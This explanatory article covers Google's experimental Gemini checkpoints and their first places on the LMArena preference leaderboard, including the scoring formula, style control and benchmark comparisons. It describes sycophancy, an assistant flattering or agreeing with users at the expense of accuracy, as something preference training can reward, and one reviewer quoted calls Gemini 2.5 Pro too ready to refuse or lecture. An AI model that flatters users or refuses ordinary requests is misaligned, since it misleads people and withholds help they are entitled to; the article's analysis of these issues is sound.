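# Google's experimental Gemini releases and the LMArena preference rankings

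## How the arena ranks models and what an experimental Gemini release is

Between August 2024 and June 2025, Google released a series of experimental versions of Gemini, its family of large language models, that took first place on a public website where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous chatbot answers. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. AI companies quote its rankings when they launch a model, and journalists repeat them. The rankings measure which answers people prefer, and people can prefer an answer for its length, layout or agreeable tone as well as its accuracy. It is therefore uncertain what Google's first places meant for people who use Gemini.

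### Who built the arena

The arena came out of LMSYS, a research collaboration. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a long critique of the rankings, traces LMSYS to UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the site on 3 May 2023, about a week after it opened. Its table covered nine open models and about 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own chatbot, Vicuna, in first place.

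In September 2024 the project moved to its own website as LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) cites independence as the reason. The Berkeley researchers who ran it then formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)* dates to April 2025, and raised $100 million a month later at a $600 million valuation. The company has since shortened the site's name to Arena, saying the platform had outgrown the "LM". It makes its money by selling evaluations, and Arena's *FAQ* lists model developers among the buyers, so some of the ranked companies are also its customers. By June 2026 Arena had counted more than 82 million votes.

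### What happens in a vote

A visitor types any question or request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before pressing one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists these as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also chat with models they choose by name, but Arena leaves those sessions out of the ranking unless the site turns them into blind battles.

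The arena's designers chose to have voters compare answers rather than mark them out of ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the method, that a large crowd of strangers would not share a grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers is better. But each voter decides what "better" means, and nobody has to check a fact or run a piece of code before voting.

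By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least seven in ten ended after a single exchange. About 77% were in English. Answers averaged 269 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly 200 words.

Voting is meant to be blind, but a visitor can ask a model who made it, so the operators at first removed conversations that contained the name of a model or company. In July 2025 they added a classifier for prompts that try to expose a model's identity. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that such cases made up under 4% of votes. A filter for prompts that many visitors repeat removed about 10% more.

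### From votes to scores

The arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared two at a time. Each chatbot gets a single number, its arena score. If A and B are the scores of two models, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Take a model that leads another by 40 points. Then (B − A)/400 is −0.1, and 10 to the power −0.1 is about 0.794. One divided by 1.794 gives 0.557, so the leader should win about 55.7% of the decisive votes between them, or 557 in a thousand. Other leads convert in the same way:

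| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 24 | 53.4% |
| 40 | 55.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A lead that sounds large in an announcement often reflects only a modest difference in how often voters prefer each model. When one model leads another by 40 points, the lower-rated model still wins more than four in ten comparisons between them.

Ties complicate the conversion a little. When LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) adopted the model, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under that rule, 55.7% is the leader's average score per vote, which equals its share of decisive votes only if there are no ties. If a fifth of the votes were ties, the same 40 points would mean that the leader won about 57.2% of the rest.

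A computer finds the scores that make the votes actually cast as probable as possible. The scale's starting point is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 points to every model would change none of the predictions. In June 2025 Google announced a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a score of 1470 and said that the same model would become the stable release. The stable Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 in the worked example for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, but this is because the example uses a sample of votes and a different zero, not because the model changed.

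Google's announcement called its gain an "Elo" gain, after the chess rating that the arena used in its first months. Elo updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight, which suits people who improve or decline. Most chatbots do not change between votes, so in December 2023 LMSYS replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all votes at once and ignores their order. The fit also assumes that a name always refers to the same model, so LMSYS stopped pooling votes for different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and scored the March 2023 version at 1201 and the June version at 1152. Each dated release of Gemini likewise has its own row and score.

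### Intervals and shared ranks

The arena estimates scores from votes, so each score carries sampling error, and the arena publishes a 95% confidence interval around it. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance can shift a model's win rate by about three percentage points either way, which the formula converts into a little over 20 points of arena score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can enter the ranking, though most models collect more.

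Models can share a rank when their intervals overlap. Until the autumn of 2025, the arena ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose entire interval lay above its own. In the *Arena-Rank* example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, 1118 to 1131, lies entirely above all the others. The next five models score between 1075 and 1098, and no other interval lies entirely above any of theirs, so all five rank second under the old rule.

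LMArena later described this rank as "optimistic". It is based on the best case for a model and the worst case for its rivals, which favoured new models because they have few votes and wide intervals. The arena now orders models by score alone and also shows the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. In the example, OpenAI's o3 is fourth of the ten models by score but could rank anywhere from second to ninth. Google won its first places of 2024 and early 2025 under the old rule, when "number one" meant that no other model was clearly ahead.

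### How it became a headline measure

Most tests of language models in 2023 were fixed sets of questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues pointed out that these questions are rarely open-ended, that many real tasks have no single right answer, and that a fixed set loses its value once its questions leak into new models' training data. The arena instead uses new prompts from people who want something done. Chiang and colleagues also reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is the best evidence that the votes carry information about quality and not just superficial appeal.

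The arena score was also commercially attractive, because a single number from blind public voting is easy to put in a press release. Google's June 2025 announcement gave the arena gain before any coding or science test results. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, a news item on the launch three months earlier, has a fact box whose entire performance entry reads "Currently tops Chatbot Arena".

### Experimental, preview, stable

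Google classifies its Gemini releases for developers by how much it promises about them. According to its 2025 developer documentation, *Gemini models*, a stable model usually does not change, and most finished products should use one. A preview model may be unsuitable for finished products and has tighter usage limits, but Google may charge for it. An experimental model has similar limits, but Google can replace it with another model without notice and does not guarantee that it will ever become stable. These categories have shifted over time. In early 2025, Google labelled experimental models "Preview" in the menu of its own testing tool, and by 2026 it allowed preview models in finished products, with at least two weeks' warning before withdrawal.

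Google says it releases experimental models to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". Ranking first on the arena helps with the last of these. The models are checkpoints, or saved versions of work in progress, and their names often include little more than a date. Willison (2024) explained in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121* that "1121" stands for 21 November.

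A developer who built on an experimental checkpoint because it led the arena had no assurance of keeping it. Google lists gemini-exp-1206, from December 2024, as the replacement for the two Gemini 1.5 Pro checkpoints of August and the two Gemini checkpoints of November. Its own replacement was an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* confirms never went beyond the experimental stage. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro followed, and only in June 2025 a stable model. Google did release a stable Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, but does not list it as the successor to the August checkpoints.

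The label also affected documentation. A model card is a short public account of a model's abilities, known faults and safety tests. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in late March 2025 without one. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on its major new models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. Google told Fortune that any suggestion that it had broken a commitment was "inaccurate" and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version.

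*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) describes Google's general practice as publishing technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. This has some logic, because a company still testing a model in public to find its faults cannot yet document them fully. But the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro was also available in the Gemini app, to people who had no interest in testing it. They got the same answers and faced the same risks as they would have without the experimental label, but had less information about both.

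### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It can then continue a passage but makes an unreliable assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, and then on human judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments are expensive to collect. Chiang and colleagues compared the arena's data with a widely used public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which held about 339,000 conversations judged by 143 people. At the start of 2024, the arena had 243,000 conversations judged by about 90,000 unpaid users.

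Developers can't have people judge every answer a model produces during training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. In the usual design, it learns from pairs of answers using the same curve as the arena, but it scores individual answers rather than whole models. If two answers get rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Post-training then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher rewards. If the people who judged the training pairs preferred long answers even when the extra length added nothing, the reward model will learn that preference and post-training will pass it on to the assistant.

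Sycophancy is the tendency of an assistant to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. For example, a sycophantic assistant might praise a weak business plan, or apologize for a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one when the user objects. Being polite or agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Human preferences can encourage sycophancy because praise is pleasant when people judge a response, while any harm from bad advice comes later, and arena voters don't have to live with the results. Data are needed to determine whether voters reward flattery, and how strongly.

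### Four ways to win votes

A company can try to win more arena votes by improving its model's answers, for example with working code and correct facts, which also benefits its users. It can instead keep the content the same and change the presentation, with more headings, greater length or a warmer tone. This makes the answers easier to read for some users but only longer for others. The arena has a statistical correction called style control, which separates the effect of length and formatting from other influences on votes.

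A company can also test several private variants, which are unreleased models under anonymous labels, and release the one that scores highest. This best-of-N selection may well find a better model, but it also favours whichever variant was lucky in its sample of voters, so the winning score tends to overstate the model's standing until fresh votes come in. Finally, a company can train on the arena's conversations and votes. Arena's *How It Works* confirms that Arena shares some of this data with developers. Such training benefits users if their requests resemble those of arena visitors. But if visitors reward agreement, users get a more agreeable model, whether or not they need one.

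A gain of 24 points could come from any of these, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. For Gemini, the questions are how much each contributed to its rise and whether gaining the votes also made it more sycophantic.

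## The checkpoints of August to December 2024, with and without formatting

Four experimental Google checkpoints took first place on the arena between August and December 2024, and OpenAI overtook the first three. From late August, the arena also published a ranking with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. On that ranking, one of the November checkpoints dropped to fourth, while the December checkpoint stayed first.

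### Four first places in five months

The first checkpoint, Gemini 1.5 Pro Experimental 0801, was named for 1 August. Google mentioned the model's lead in the arena ranking in its Made by Google keynote on 13 August, and OpenAI ended that lead a day later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) gives OpenAI's new version of ChatGPT-4o a score of 1314, 17 points above Google's model. By the arena's formula, a model with that lead should win about 52.4% of decisive votes between the two. Visitors had cast more than 11,000 votes on OpenAI's model in the preceding week, when it was labelled "anonymous-chatbot". Google released another Gemini 1.5 Pro checkpoint on 27 August, which entered the ranking in second place.

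Gemini-Exp-1114 followed on 14 November, after a week of voting that drew more than 6,000 votes. According to Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*, it scored 1344, against 1301 for Google's previous model, and shared first place with the September version of ChatGPT-4o. With a 43-point gain, the new model should beat the old one in about 56% of votes that aren't ties. Gemini-Exp-1114 ranked first for mathematics, creative writing, instruction following, images and "hard prompts", the arena's category for demanding requests, and third for coding.

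Neowin also reported that Exp-1114 won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, 56% with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering) and 62% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the arena's scale, these rates correspond to leads of 0, 42 and 85 points. Each rate is less certain than the overall score because it is based only on votes between two models. If 300 of the 6,000 votes compared Exp-1114 with o1-preview, chance could shift the 56% by five or six percentage points either way.

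Exp-1114's joint first place depended on how its answers looked. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings until you strip away* reported that the model fell to fourth under style control. Under the ranking rule of the time, fourth place meant three models were clearly ahead of it.

OpenAI retook first place on 20 November with another ChatGPT-4o version, which had again spent a week on the arena as "anonymous-chatbot". Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024) puts its score at 1361, from about 8,000 votes. It led Google by 17 points, the same margin as in August, and was also first under style control. OpenAI said little about the update except that the model wrote better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT a major 'creativity' upgrade* (2024) quotes the company describing the writing as "more natural and engaging".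 The model's creative writing score rose from 1365 to 1402, while its mathematics rank rose only from fourth to third.

The lead lasted a day, until Google released Gemini-Exp-1121 on 21 November. The new checkpoint scored 20 points higher than Exp-1114 and tied with OpenAI for first. The arena's announcement, quoted in TestingCatalog's *Google AI Studio unveils experimental model now ranked 1 on LMArena* (2024), also ranked it second under style control. Exp-1114, released a week earlier, had by then slipped to third overall and fifth under style control. Critics later took such quick exchanges as a sign that companies were testing several variants in parallel.

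Google released Gemini-Exp-1206 on 6 December, the first anniversary of the original Gemini. Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) reported that the model ranked first overall and for hard prompts, both with and without style control. It also tied with OpenAI's o1 for coding. Superintelligence's newsletter item *Google's New Model Tops Ranking* adds that Exp-1206 shared the style-control lead with OpenAI's November model, and that Exp-1121 had by then dropped to second overall and fourth under style control.

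Rifx.Online's *Google Gemini-Exp-1206* reports a score of 1379 for Exp-1206 from 5,052 votes, against 1366 for ChatGPT-4o from almost 22,000. This blog post is a weak source because it wrongly describes the style-control rank as a measure of how well a model follows instructions about tone, but its figures fit the announced ranks.

| Checkpoint | Released | Arena score | Overall rank | Rank under style control |
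|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp 0801 | 1 August | 1297 (mid-August) | 1st, then 2nd from 14 August | 2nd (late August) |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 14 November | 1344 | Joint 1st | 4th |
| Gemini-Exp-1121 | 21 November | about 1364 | Joint 1st | 2nd |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 6 December | 1379 | 1st | Joint 1st |

The arena recalculates every score as votes arrive, so comparisons between dates are approximate. If the scores are compared directly, Exp-1206 scored 78 points higher than Google's last model before November, which corresponds to winning about 61% of votes between the two, excluding ties.

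### How style control works

The arena's operators built style control after GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top in July 2024, above models that most people considered more capable. Many users found the result hard to believe. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found two likely reasons for its ranking: GPT-4o-mini broke its answers into lists and short lines, and Claude refused too many requests.

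In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, only the identity of the two chatbots affects the predicted vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of the answers themselves: length in tokens, and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. (Chatbots produce the last three with Markdown, a set of simple typed symbols that a website turns into formatting.) If a and b are the values of a feature in the two answers, style control starts from the relative difference:

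(a − b) / (a + b)

The relative difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens is 0.02. It rises to 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, because the same 20-token gap makes one answer twice as long as the other. LMSYS then normalized the four features to put them on the same scale. One unit on that scale is normally one standard deviation, which measures how much a feature typically varies between two answers.

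The predicted chance that a voter prefers model A becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the models, the four z terms are the normalized differences in style, and each γ is the weight of one feature. Multiplying a β or a γ by about 174 converts it to arena points. The calculation finds all the β and γ values together and can separate them because the same models meet many times with answers of varying length. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long for that pairing, the extra wins count toward the weight for length, and the model's score reflects only what remains.

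LMSYS published two sets of weights, one for all four features together and one for the three formatting features without length. The conversion to points assumes that one unit is one standard deviation.

| Feature | Weight, all four together | Equivalent in arena points | Weight without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
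| Bold | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. The formatting weights shrank when LMSYS included length because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long, so without a length term those weights reflected both effects. A typical advantage in length was worth about 43 points, coincidentally as much as Exp-1114's whole gain over Google's previous model.

Suppose two models give answers of equal substance, but model A uses 400 tokens and model B uses 200. The relative difference in length is 200/600, or 0.33. Assume that this is one standard deviation and that the weight of length, estimated from the votes on all other models, is 0.249. Voters should then prefer A about 56.2% of the time. The ordinary ranking gives A a 43-point lead, while style control attributes all of that lead to length and scores the two models as equal.

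If A instead won 600 of 1,000 votes, it would lead by 70 points in the ordinary ranking and by 27 under style control. If it won 530, it would be 21 points ahead in the ordinary ranking but 22 behind under style control, because a model whose answers are that much longer would be expected to win more often.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the effect of shorter answers. Google updated its Gemini 1.5 models in September 2024, and Neowin reported that their default answers became 5 to 20% shorter. With the spread assumed above and everything else unchanged, cuts of that size would lower a model's ordinary arena score by about 3 to 14 points. A company that shortens its models' answers because developers want them shorter can therefore expect a slightly lower arena score.

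### Which models rose and fell

In August 2024 the adjustment lowered small models' rankings most. Grok-2-mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 6th to 18th, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also moved from second to joint first on hard prompts. LMSYS listed Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, among the models that rose substantially, but its table shows the model in sixth place before and after the adjustment, with a rise of one place on hard prompts.

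The effect of style on a particular model can differ from what the overall weights suggest. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone and 8th when it adjusted for formatting alone. Formatting had little weight on average, but the model's plain layout seems to have lowered its rank more than its brevity did.

Length and layout contributed little to the ranks of the top Gemini models in August. Google's two August checkpoints were second overall with and without the adjustment for these features. On hard prompts, the adjustment moved the 0801 version from second to third and the 0827 version from second to joint first. Other Gemini models fell further. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's smaller model, dropped from 6th to 9th, and the April preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 11th to 18th.

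Exp-1114 fell to fourth when the ranking controlled for formatting, which means its answers had more of the features that go with winning votes than its rivals' answers had. VentureBeat presented the fall as a sign that companies can score well by optimizing surface features without improving reasoning or reliability. Companies can do this, but the fall does not establish that Google did. Google could have trained for those features, or they could have come with a general change in how the model explains things. The change in rank also does not give the size of the effect, since a few points can separate first from fourth when the leading models are close together.

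Exp-1121 lost one place under style control and Exp-1206 lost none. If presentation had been the main source of Google's gains that autumn, these later checkpoints should have fallen in the same way. This is the best evidence in Google's favour from 2024, because in three weeks Google's score rose by about 35 points while its rank came to depend less on length and layout. It is still unclear whether style control removes all superficial effects and nothing else.

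### When length is part of the quality

Extra length can make an answer better. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes the answer longer and also more likely to be correct. If voters then reward correct answers, style control attributes some of that reward to length. Because one weight applies to every model, style control takes the same number of points from a model that shows useful working as from one that pads. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials, in which an experimenter would vary the length or formatting.

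The size of the weights also depends on which features the analyst includes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a similar method to about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French-language arena run by the French government. With only formatting in the model, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. With length, vocabulary and sentence structure added, the figure for bold fell to 11%, and the effect of lists was too small to distinguish from zero. Length had the largest weight in the model that included only length and formatting, but its figure was about 8% in the model that also included the language measures. Variety of vocabulary, at nearly 17%, had a stronger association with winning than any formatting feature.

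Those percentages are not directly comparable with LMSYS's weights, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between two answers rather than the relative one. Still, LMSYS's large weight for length probably includes some effects of vocabulary and other qualities that its model left out. The link between bold text and winning was also much weaker in conversations with several turns. Most conversations on the original arena end after one exchange, so its voters may be more influenced by layout. The French researchers caution that users choose whether to continue, so the difference may come from the users rather than the extra turns.

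Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether the adjusted ranking agreed better with independent tests of capability, as it should if style control removed only bias. With all the features included, the adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks, but the comparison gave no evidence that the new order measured capability better than the old one. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side. On that reading, neither joint first nor fourth place was the true rank of Exp-1114, and The Decoder claimed too much when it described style control as a measure of "pure content performance".

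What people say they value doesn't settle whether length is a bias. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much various qualities of an AI answer mattered to them, then rated more than 29,000 answers. On average, they rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and the wording of refusals were linked to their ratings at least as strongly as text measures meant to capture the qualities they had named. People may reward surface features without realizing it, or the text measures may have been poor stand-ins for accuracy and helpfulness. People who asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, whereas style control applies a single average weight to everyone.

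### Tone and confidence

None of the four features in the 2024 version of style control measures tone. Two answers with the same length and layout get the same adjustment even if one is warm and certain and the other is dry and full of caveats. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite earlier research in which raters overestimated how factual assertive answers were, so a confident tone can win an answer more votes than its accuracy warrants.

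The arena's staff looked at tone in April 2025, after users noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation. They then added the tones and the number of emojis to the style-control calculation.

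Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers attributed this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh reply.

Those win rates overstate the effect of tone because they don't control for which models wrote the answers, and a cheerful model may also be newer, stronger or wordier than a neutral one. In the full calculation, which controls for model, length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. The effect of tone was therefore detectable but much smaller than that of length, and emojis had almost no effect. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7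 rose.

The analysis implies that the style-control ranks of late 2024 did not account for every aspect of style. Exp-1206 kept first place after the adjustment for length and layout, but some of its remaining lead could have come from tone. The analysis did not test whether voters preferred agreement to correction, so it does not measure sycophancy.

### From a second column to the default

In 2024 the arena ordered models by their ordinary scores, so readers had to look for the adjusted rank. Google and OpenAI could therefore announce a first place without mentioning the adjustment. The arena still used this order in early 2025. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face ranks Grok-3 first overall but third in a separate column for style control.

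The style-controlled ranking later became the arena's default, and LLM Reference, a site that tracks AI models, labelled it that way by the autumn of 2026. The exact date of the switch is uncertain. LMArena's changelog for mid-July to early September 2025 lists other changes of method but not this one, so the switch probably came before or after those weeks. Scores from the newer default ranking are not directly comparable with the 1344 or 1379 of late 2024, because the newer ranking adjusts for length and formatting.

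### Whether voters notice mistakes

Style control would matter less if voters reliably caught errors, because a long, attractive answer that was wrong would lose anyway. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* by having crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This fits the large weight for length. A plausible reason is that readers see brevity and bad grammar at once but have to know or look up a fact to spot an error. The study did not use arena votes, so it doesn't show how often voters there miss such errors.

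Surge AI's estimate is much harsher. Its staff reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan has almost twice the area. In another, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge AI blames unpaid visitors who skim for two seconds and reward length, bold headings and emojis.

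Surge AI sells human evaluation and training data, so it competes with the arena and gains if customers distrust the arena. It did not publish how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it counted ties. Ties matter because, if every vote had a clear winner, a disagreement rate of 52% would make arena voters slightly worse than a coin toss. The arena's designers had found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters, though they too had an interest in the result. Surge AI's claim about emojis also conflicts with the arena's analysis of tone, which found no benefit from them. The two examples show that voters sometimes choose a plainly wrong answer, but the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

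### Reporters' tests of the checkpoints

Some journalists who tried the new models found that they performed worse than their top ranking suggested. Beebom's *Google's Experimental Gemini Model Tops the Leaderboard, But Stumbles in My Tests* gave Exp-1114 four puzzles. The model counted only two r's in "strawberry", advised balancing a carton of nine eggs on a bottle, and got a puzzle about brothers and sisters wrong, but correctly said that "vague" contains no q. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the egg and family puzzles. Arena voters had nonetheless preferred Exp-1114 in 56% of its comparisons with o1-preview, and the reviewer was surprised that it ranked first for hard prompts.

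One correct answer out of four is very weak evidence of a model's general ability. Even if the four puzzles were a random sample of such questions, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The reviewer was instead reusing prompts from earlier comparisons, including at least one that leading models were known to fail. The failures can still be checked against correct answers, and they show that a model could top the arena's hard-prompt category and fail at counting letters.

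Willison used a single prompt, which asks for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. When he showed Exp-1121 its own drawing, the model described an insect, "possibly a bee or an ant", on a vehicle. Two weeks later he gave Exp-1206 the same prompt and wrote that the result was the best he had seen from any model (Willison 2024, *New Gemini model*). The improvement matches the rise in the arena score, but the comparison uses only two drawings, and the same model can produce a better or worse one on a second try.

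The arena's separate web development leaderboard is a stronger test, because it combines many votes on one kind of task. Voters there can judge the web page that the model's code produces, so headings and bold text in the explanation should count for less. In a version of that leaderboard that Willison reproduced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was first with a score of 1213, and Exp-1206 was second with 1017. With that gap, Exp-1206, which led the main arena, would lose about three in four decisive votes to Claude.

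## Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June 2025

Google released three public versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten weeks, and each ranked first on LMArena. Google and outside testers also ran the model on many tests with fixed answers, so it is a better case than the 2024 checkpoints for judging how much of Google's lead came from capability.

| Version | Released | Google's label | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
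| 03-25 | 25 March | Experimental, then also preview | 1437 |
| 05-06 | 6 May | Preview | about 1446 |
| 06-05 | 5 June | Preview, then stable | 1470 |

The March score comes from *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. The May score is the June score minus the 24-point gain that Google reported.

### A 40-point lead in March

Before the launch, Google tested the March version on the arena under the name "nebula". Sharma (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* that the model entered the ranking 40 points ahead of its closest rivals, xAI's Grok-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In late 2024, Google and OpenAI had traded first place with leads of under 20 points.

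Sharma called the jump the largest ever seen on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* ranked it second, behind the jump when GPT-4 Turbo overtook Claude 1, but added that companies were not really training for the arena then. OpenAI soon narrowed the gap with a version of GPT-4o dated 26 March, which scored 1406. Google still led by 31 points, which corresponds to winning about 54.4% of decisive votes.

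According to Sharma, the March version ranked first in every category, and it held first place alone in mathematics, creative writing, instruction following, longer queries and multi-turn conversations. Sharma does not list style control among the categories, so the March version only probably ranked first there. The May version's first place under style control is certain, because the arena's staff named that category when they announced that the version ranked first in all text categories. Learn Prompting reproduced the announcement.

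Google attributed the March result partly to style. Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote in the launch post *Gemini 2.5* that the lead indicated "a highly capable model equipped with high-quality style". He did not describe the style or say how many points it added.

### Results on tests without votes

Gemini-Exp-1114's fall to fourth under style control had raised the possibility that Google's arena lead was only a matter of presentation. Tests with fixed answers can check this, because a grader compares the answer with a key or runs the code, and headings and a pleasant tone earn no marks. Buntz (2025), in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*, reproduced Google's own comparison and picked out the results where a competitor did better:

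| Test | Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | Higher rival result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions | 18.8% | None among models without tools |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 84.8% (multiple attempts) |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7% | Grok 3 Beta, 93.3% (multiple attempts) |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming problems | 70.4% | o3-mini, 74.1% |
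| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 63.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.3% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 52.9% | GPT-4.5, 62.5% |

Gemini's science and mathematics scores came from one attempt per question, so its rivals' higher scores there do not show that they were better. Gemini and Claude differed by 0.8 points on GPQA Diamond, which is fewer than two of its 198 questions. Claude's lead in software repair and GPT-4.5's lead in factual recall were much larger.

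Other people's tests mostly agreed with Google's numbers. Interconnects noted that the model topped independent evaluations run by the data company Scale. *Gemini 2.5 Pro takes the top spot on key benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives scores of 83% on GPQA Diamond and 17.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly lower than Google's figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected further results in *Gemini 2.5 is the new SOTA* ("state of the art"). The model led WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code, with a failure rate of 9% compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a word-grouping puzzle it scored 54.1, more than double the 23.1 of an earlier Gemini reasoning model. Three OpenAI models did better, the best of them scoring 82.3.

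Presentation alone does not explain Gemini's lead, because the model matched or beat its strongest competitors on these tests in science and mathematics. But the tests do not explain the whole 40 points either, since rivals were level or ahead on several of them, and a more capable model can also be better at pleasing voters. In creative writing, Arena voters put Gemini alone in first place, but its performance was mediocre on a creative writing benchmark that Mowshowitz cites.

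Charm probably doesn't explain the model's lead in March. Mowshowitz described the model as "not being friendly or engaging" and as too ready to refuse or lecture, and thought it remarkable that it led the arena anyway. Interconnects found it "sort of bland" next to GPT-4.5 and Claude. These impressions agree, but they come from only a few reviewers and are not a measurement of tone.

### The May version and the redirected name

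Google released the second version on 6 May, two weeks earlier than planned, to give developers access before Google I/O, its annual developer conference. Most of the changes concerned code. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) described better web interfaces, better editing of existing code and fewer errors in function calling, where a model calls another program to carry out a step. The new version replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top of the arena's web development leaderboard. In December, Gemini-Exp-1206 had trailed an earlier Claude there by almost 200 points, and Mowshowitz had found the March version well behind in second place. The May version also led the arena's leaderboard for questions about images by about 70 points, which corresponds to winning 60% of decisive votes.

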